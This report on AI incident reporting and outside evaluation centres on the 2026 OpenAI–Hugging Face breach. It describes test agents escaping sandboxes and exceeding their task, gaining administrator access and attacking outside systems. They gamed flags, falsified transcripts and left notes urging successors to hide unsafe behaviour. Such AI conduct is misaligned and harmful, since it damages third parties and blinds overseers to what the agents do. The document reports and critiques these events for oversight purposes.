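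Their example concerns chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But counting the people or conversations behind each entry gave two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries described individuals and three described safety tests, so almost all of the increase must come from the remaining three, which each covered many cases. One of those drew on a statement from OpenAI about its own users, which shows that a single company's decision to publish can change the apparent scale of a problem by several orders of magnitude.

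It is also unclear what should count as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unresolved question. The fault that left Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers off for contractors could count as one incident or as 1,197, the number of transcripts the company's later search flagged as high risk. Reports should give both the number of faults and the number of times each one had an effect.

The missing figure is usually the amount of use. Companies know how many sessions their agents run, but Stein and Dunlop note that competition and privacy make them reluctant to share such data. They cite as a precedent the anonymised payment data that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives from credit card providers. A statistical office could similarly collect session counts from AI developers, by type of agent and level of access, and publish only industry totals.

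Planted tests can help estimate the share of incidents that go unreported. If a company catches 60% of the harmful acts it plants as tests and confirms 30 real ones in a quarter, the true number is probably nearer 50. Since monitors tend to do better on planted tests than on real incidents, even 50 may be too low.

### Reporting near misses

Monitors could add most to public knowledge by reporting near misses, because nobody else sees them. When an agent tries to upload a password and a firewall stops it, the attempt reveals the same tendency as a successful upload but harms no one. Other companies may have agents with the same tendency and no firewall to stop them. OpenAI found that its standing instructions had encouraged agents to work around access restrictions. If another developer knew this, it could check its own instructions for the same fault in an afternoon.

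Some researchers want the law to require reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses. They include Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite. One argument for this is that some harms seem trivial individually and serious only when added up. The main argument against it is that it would create work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

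An authority's workload depends on which alerts developers must report. No authority could read every transcript that a large developer's monitors flag. But if ten developers each confirmed 45 alerts a quarter, as the invented company did, the authority would receive 450 reports, or about seven each working day, which a small office could read. A sensible rule might cover any confirmed case in which an agent did something it had no permission to do, and only luck or a single safeguard prevented harm. Repeated cases with the same cause could go into one report with a count.

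### Compulsion, confidentiality and the fear of liability

The weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies choose what to report. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024, when only voluntary schemes existed, that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies. Companies have since published some embarrassing incidents, often in detail, but they chose when to do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to collect reports systematically. No safety policy prevents every harm, and an existing regulator may be able to deal with a problem revealed by a report without any new law on AI.

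Confidential reporting aims to encourage candour by promising people that their reports won't be used against them. In the best-known scheme, from American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use these accounts to punish the people who wrote them, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

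AI incident reports would be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and an account of agents that used a German wiki as a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. Keeping reports confidential would require limiting who reads them as well as removing names. A promise of confidentiality might work better for individual employees, who could describe a near miss that their managers had decided not to mention.

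Reports can also be both mandatory and confidential, as they are in California and New York. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and the details of weaknesses, and it probably makes companies franker, but outsiders can't check whether the state acted on the reports. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions, so an authority that only files reports away will gain little from either system.

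The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that it may discourage companies from looking for problems. A confirmed alert is written evidence that a developer knew about a problem, and it may end up in court. Under California's law, the duty to report begins with discovery, so a company with a weak monitor has less to report and less to explain in court. New York's test of reasonable belief doesn't remove this advantage, because a company must still have learned the relevant facts before it has to report.

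New York's lawmakers have tried to reduce the fear. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes how companies can report an incident while distinguishing what they controlled from what others did. The final text of the Act lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. It gives private citizens no new right to sue over violations, but it leaves their existing rights alone, so a victim could still bring an ordinary claim for damages.

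The RAISE Act likewise penalizes a developer for failing to report, making false statements or breaking its own safety framework, but not for having an incident. A developer that reports promptly is therefore in a better position under the Act than one that stays silent. The main remaining deterrents to reporting are private lawsuits and bad publicity, and their effect is hard to measure. Fear of liability doesn't always prevent disclosure. Anthropic published the incidents it found in its July 2026 search, although it began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

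Lawmakers could deal with the incentive directly by requiring companies to monitor. Both states already require large developers to publish, and comply with, a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. If that framework had to include a minimum level of monitoring, with planted tests to show that the monitor works, a company could no longer reduce its legal exposure by monitoring less. The law could then protect near-miss reports that a company files in good faith and on time from use as evidence of fault, while leaving the underlying transcripts available to courts. A company that hid an incident or destroyed its records would get no protection.

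## The Hugging Face attack, from first signals to outside inquiry

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The first signs had appeared in OpenAI's records that spring, and staff noticed some of them in late May and again on 27 June. Even so, Hugging Face discovered and ended the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

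The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without internet access, and intended each to work alone. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network, to install the tools they needed.

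The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which uses UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who is known to have noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | Nobody |
| 12 May | An agent left a note there, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
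| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | Nobody until 5 July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call responders, who let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Artifactory crashed; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing | OpenAI's security team |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody |
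| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | The public |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert | OpenAI's responders, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged its role | The public |

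### Two months of warnings

The agents began leaving notes because they were stuck. On 12 May, one agent couldn't get a file it needed and left a note, guessing that another agent might have it. Others found notes like this and replied, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

The team that noticed this in late May had the earliest known chance to raise the alarm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

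The responders on 27 June knew more. They traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into other systems. They could have pressed for the run to be stopped, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The agents' behaviour may have looked normal because the run was a test of hacking ability. OpenAI now says behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

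On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They then rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The technical report dates the rebuild to 6 July, but OpenAI's shorter summary lists it under 8 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

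Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI later found further signs in its training records. During one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch, and sometimes earned rewards for it. A monitor reading the transcripts from that run during training might have alerted staff while they could still correct the behaviour.

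### Five days in July

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

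Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they kept looking for ways to fool an automated grader, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

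Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as searching for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This matters because a monitor told to look for stolen answers could overlook an agent that is studying how it will be graded.

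On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Early the next day, agents used an unknown weakness to extract internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

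The two companies' records don't match exactly. OpenAI dates the start of the events to 8 July, while Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July. That gap makes sense because Hugging Face couldn't see what happened inside OpenAI. A second discrepancy is harder to explain. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's timeline shows them running commands there with full control at 04:01 on 9 July, more than seven hours before OpenAI's first confirmed evidence of this activity.

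Only OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning during the attack, in which some agents wrote plainly that they were acting outside their task. But OpenAI was not running the monitoring that would have caught this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitors had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems and eventually locked them out. By then the attack had already slowed because many of the agents had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators don't know. These included all the main coordinators the investigators identified.

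### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company could not rely on some providers' models because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

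Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI system was responsible but could not say which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

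OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, after agents had turned to the company's internal systems. A security tool detected unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

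On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The companies identified the attacker only when they compared what each had found.

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, well within the 15 days that California normally allows for incident reports to the state. The long delay came earlier, in the eight days between the agents' entry into Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. An easy check might have saved three of those days. When a company reports an attack by an unknown AI system, every developer with capable agents could search its agents' records for that company's name.

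Shutting down the model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was off. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still running and shut it down too.

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began when the agents first obtained internal data from the production systems, at 04:38 on 11 July, that alert would have come before they found the 14 credentials. Stopping the run at that point would probably have prevented the attack.

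Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this claim. For its investigation, the company also used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed monitor benefited from that work, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The responders on 27 June knew that agents had caused the alert, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute rule that would have required them to pause the run, because they knew the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

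It is also unclear whether the records a monitor would have read were accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those reviewed, so that the transcript showed one action while the agent carried out another. Every case found was a small, obvious test of the technique, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, and OpenAI should say whether they do.

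OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, not to the company's total, though the figure varies widely between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers. The company also halted reinforcement-learning training of its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the attack.

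### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this one. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to conduct such an inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

They originally had two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. The extra visits considerably changed their findings. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. They realised only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of one of the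 leading agents.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They estimate this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

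The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. They covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation, the events of May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems.

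The full report gives the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research gives it as 7 to 13 July. This makes little practical difference because nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone. The investigators write that, except where the published report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

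METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

### Asking GPT-5.6 Sol about GPT-5.6 Sol

The investigators used most of that computing to read the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed further agents. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

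GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers, so the inquiry had the same weakness as a monitor that reviews copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

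The analysis agents also made plainer mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect other errors remain. They noticed no deliberate lies, but aren't confident they would have detected any.

They say all this left them less sure of their findings than they would be about an incident simple enough to investigate by hand. They also say that without AI they could not have carried out a similar inquiry in the time they had.

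Hugging Face avoided part of this problem by using a model from another developer. The outside inquiry could have done the same by running a downloaded model on OpenAI's own computers. Even having that model reread 50 transcripts would have given some idea of how much GPT-5.6 Sol's leniency had affected the results, though it would not have revealed mistakes that both models made.

### Can an inquiry on these terms be independent?

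Critics argue that the outside inquiry can't be independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, selected the data and could remove non-public information from the text. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics want a body more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission.

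The investigators' account supports part of this objection. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed to consider its future access.

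The best reply is the report itself. It describes hundreds of agents joining the attack, though many recognised that it was outside their task, and others falsifying their own records. Its findings on tampering are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. It also describes its limits in enough detail for critics to use them against it. When the investigators complained about missing data, OpenAI supplied more, which a company interested only in good publicity might have refused to do.

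Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different things. The inquiry is fairly strong evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but it contains almost no evidence of what OpenAI's staff did. The public still has only OpenAI's word on why the May observations didn't reach the right people and why responders let the June run continue. Investigating either question would have required internal messages and interviews with the responders, and OpenAI, as the company under investigation, had the most reason to keep that subject out of scope.

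### Who received which findings, and when

OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about one weakness in its software on 6 July, the day after OpenAI began investigating the outage. JFrog needed that information to fix its product, and OpenAI could share it without explaining what its agents had been doing.

Hugging Face learned only on 20 July that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, a week after it had locked them out. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. A message on 11 July naming OpenAI and listing the credentials its agents had found would have been far more useful to Hugging Face than a long technical report in August.

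Hugging Face, the victim, made its technical account public well before OpenAI, the developer. Willison (2026) linked to Hugging Face's timeline on his weblog in late July, while OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as the outside inquiry. OpenAI had disclosed some of the missing history earlier in August, when it told a security conference about the May message boards and the attack on its own systems. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

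What OpenAI's team had seen in late May was also relevant to other AI developers. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too. If OpenAI had shared a short description of the behaviour at the time, those companies could have searched their own systems for it in June, and they would have had a reason to ask OpenAI what it was doing about its own agents.

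## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The Hugging Face inquiry followed an emergency, but outsiders also did planned work inside AI companies in 2026, some of it before the attack. Each assessor's access depended on its agreement with the company. The table compares eight of these arrangements. OpenAI announced the last four together on 16 November.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Access and length | Payment | Publication and redaction |
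|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment | Each company's strongest internal models, with raw chain of thought, and private information on monitoring; covers 16 February to 16 March | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | The companies could not veto the report, but could redact their own information or leave silently |
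| METR's exercise at Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | Work inside the company, begun by an Anthropic employee | As above | METR discussed some findings for the first time in the *Frontier Risk Report* |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | Code, documents and some technical staff; 21 July to 11 August | As above for METR | Full report to OpenAI, broad summary to the public; OpenAI could redact the summary |
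| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September | Anthropic pays | Not settled in September |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions; six people for four months | OpenAI pays | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
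| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; possibly its monitors later | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No fee, though METR may accept computing credits | Public findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and transcripts; six weeks from early December | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
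| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI pays | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

### What METR gave up to get four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the most companies. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four developers. Each developer then chose which of its non-public details METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report.

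The developers had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its evaluations for approval. METR sent the developers a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but made clear that it wasn't asking for permission.

METR says its dependence on good working relationships with AI companies influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It was one reason METR offered companies a silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main assessment. It told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it didn't disclose the removal of some details that supported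 its main claims.

Some of these choices are reasonable by themselves. Any careful evaluator leaves out claims it can't defend. Letting a company leave silently is harder to justify, because it affects what readers can infer from the list of participants. If a fifth company had joined and then left after METR found something embarrassing, the public report would look the same.

A reader commenting on METR's summary thought that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation, which was probably true in the spring. By the autumn, OpenAI had to reassure the public about the Hugging Face attack, and it had promised independent assessments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. A company in that position needs an evaluation but can choose who provides it, so an evaluator that insists on better terms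 may lose the work to one that doesn't.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It wants future assessments, by METR or anyone else, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Three weeks testing OpenAI's monitor

METR has also tested the monitors themselves. An Anthropic employee proposed METR's exercise at the company, separately from the risk report. Starting this way is easy, but an arrangement that depends on one employee can end when that person leaves.

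The exercise at OpenAI was more formal. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. The exercise started on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it examined the monitoring system as a whole, not the attack.

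Two researchers took only three weeks to find several new weaknesses in a system OpenAI had been running since the previous autumn. That is good evidence for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

The public learned about the exercise much later than OpenAI did, and in much less detail. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then, OpenAI had expanded the system and reported fixes that METR and Redwood had not checked. The summary therefore described an earlier version of the system, and no independent party had tested the newer one.

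Keeping the details of the weaknesses secret was justified, but publishing their number and severity, and how many remained after a second test, would have been safe. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations, including about redactions.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Six days later, it appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

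This role is broader than the one in any of OpenAI's November agreements. But Anthropic described its aims before working out many of the details, while OpenAI's assessors have published specific terms. Anthropic noted that there is no standard yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. The role may also become narrower when lawyers write it into a contract.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can assess other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

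On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". It set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

1. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
2. It should not have other significant commercial business with them.
3. It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

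The letter does not forbid companies from paying their evaluators, so Anthropic's payments could meet the third condition as long as Accenture earns as much for a harsh report as for a favorable one. The second condition is harder for Accenture to meet because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and so may earn money by installing the products of the companies it evaluates. If Claude became an important part of that business, a damaging report on Claude could reduce Accenture's sales to its clients.

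Anthropic sees Accenture's experience with how businesses use AI as an advantage. That experience is useful for assessing products that customers use, but less so for determining whether an unreleased model misbehaves during training. For that work, the evaluator mostly needs technical skill and no incentive to be lenient with the company.

Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money can also face doubts about their independence. Anthropic was in talks with METR about a similar role, which METR would fund itself. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. An evaluator can have such ties without taking such funding, so it should disclose its personal and professional ties as well as its income.

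### What Sam Altman promised in September

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The terms OpenAI announced two months later give them much less access.

OpenAI's safety agreement with four firms gives assessors far more access than a public interface would. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what that access can include, such as model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. But what each assessor gets depends on its task, which OpenAI helps define.

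Apollo Research has the largest team with a published size. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control, or those of its successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's own findings support the concern about successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

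To investigate, Apollo can read relevant code and training results, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and can question intermediate versions of the model. The agreement limits this access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data would make it look bad.

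METR's agreement gives it more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is less expansive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. There may be many of these. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that month, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

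The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Its staff can use their own tools, read many old transcripts and request more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this will hurt OpenAI much more if it lacks good reasons for refusing.

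Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Because Transluce is one of the assessors, its account settles the question of Altman's promise more clearly than any outside critic could.

A larger gap, as Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this check the primary job of an embedded evaluator. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest. It is a broader assessment, due to take about eight weeks in early 2027, that includes how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

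### OpenAI's reasons and the replies to them

OpenAI says it limits access mainly because it has to protect confidential information and keep its systems secure, and because nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessments. It therefore describes the November agreements as a first phase and expects to deepen these relationships.

AI companies have reason to worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR, for example, has seen non-public information from four competing companies within a year. The protocols OpenAI published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens the people who will work on site. Transluce's terms allow this screening to cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds for excluding someone. But a company could use any of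 them as a pretext to exclude a particularly persistent investigator, so it should give its reasons in writing.

Critics accept some secrecy but object to specific limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees. She argues that employees are important because they can point out what an outsider has missed.

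OpenAI's security argument doesn't fully address her point. OpenAI already lets assessors read some source code, and an assessor reading messages on a supervised company laptop could take away no more than one reading code on it. Slack does contain private conversations and legal advice, which is a reason to exclude some channels or have someone filter search results, but not a strong reason to exclude every channel. Staff messages from May and June, for example, would be the obvious place to learn why nobody stopped the agents after the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack.

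Mother Jones objects more broadly that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation has the final say over much of its content and offers each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. They don't show that the assessments will be worthless, because Apollo and Transluce can publish unfavourable findings and explain what OpenAI kept from them. An assessment with known limits can still reveal a serious problem, though it provides much weaker evidence that no problem exists.

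Starting small makes more sense if later stages follow. A six-week pilot lets both sides learn which records matter and how long redactions take, but its limited scope can become permanent if the company never has to agree to anything broader. Transluce has a follow-up planned, with an approximate date. METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement in November for a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, and had not settled its scope.

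Apollo's pilot suggests that scope can be a problem even after both sides have signed the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, thought OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said that this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. EconoTimes is a small outlet, and OpenAI may read the agreement differently. If the report is accurate, Apollo could draw some conclusions about that part of that model's training, but hardly any about whether OpenAI's models attempt subversion during internal use, one of its four questions.

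### Unreleased models and private reports

Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about it. Under that restriction, the public report on the Hugging Face attack would have had to leave out most of the agents involved, because they ran on an unreleased model.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding how it built a model that competitors haven't seen. But customers and independent researchers can't test such a model, so the public has little protection from it other than the outside assessor's findings. A reasonable compromise would let OpenAI withhold the model's name and design while the assessor publishes what the model did and how serious it was. OpenAI accepted roughly this arrangement in the Hugging Face inquiry.

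Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the full findings will reach people besides the company's managers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes similar access to full reports across the programme. The committee can also talk to the assessors directly. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can raise the dispute with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go straight to the committee.

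This is much better than a report that only the audited team reads. Directors can compare the redacted and unredacted versions and ask managers why a passage was removed. But the committee is part of the OpenAI organisation, and the public can't see whether it acts on what it learns. It could make its role more convincing by publishing how many disputes it heard over each assessment and how many it decided in the assessor's favour.

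### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

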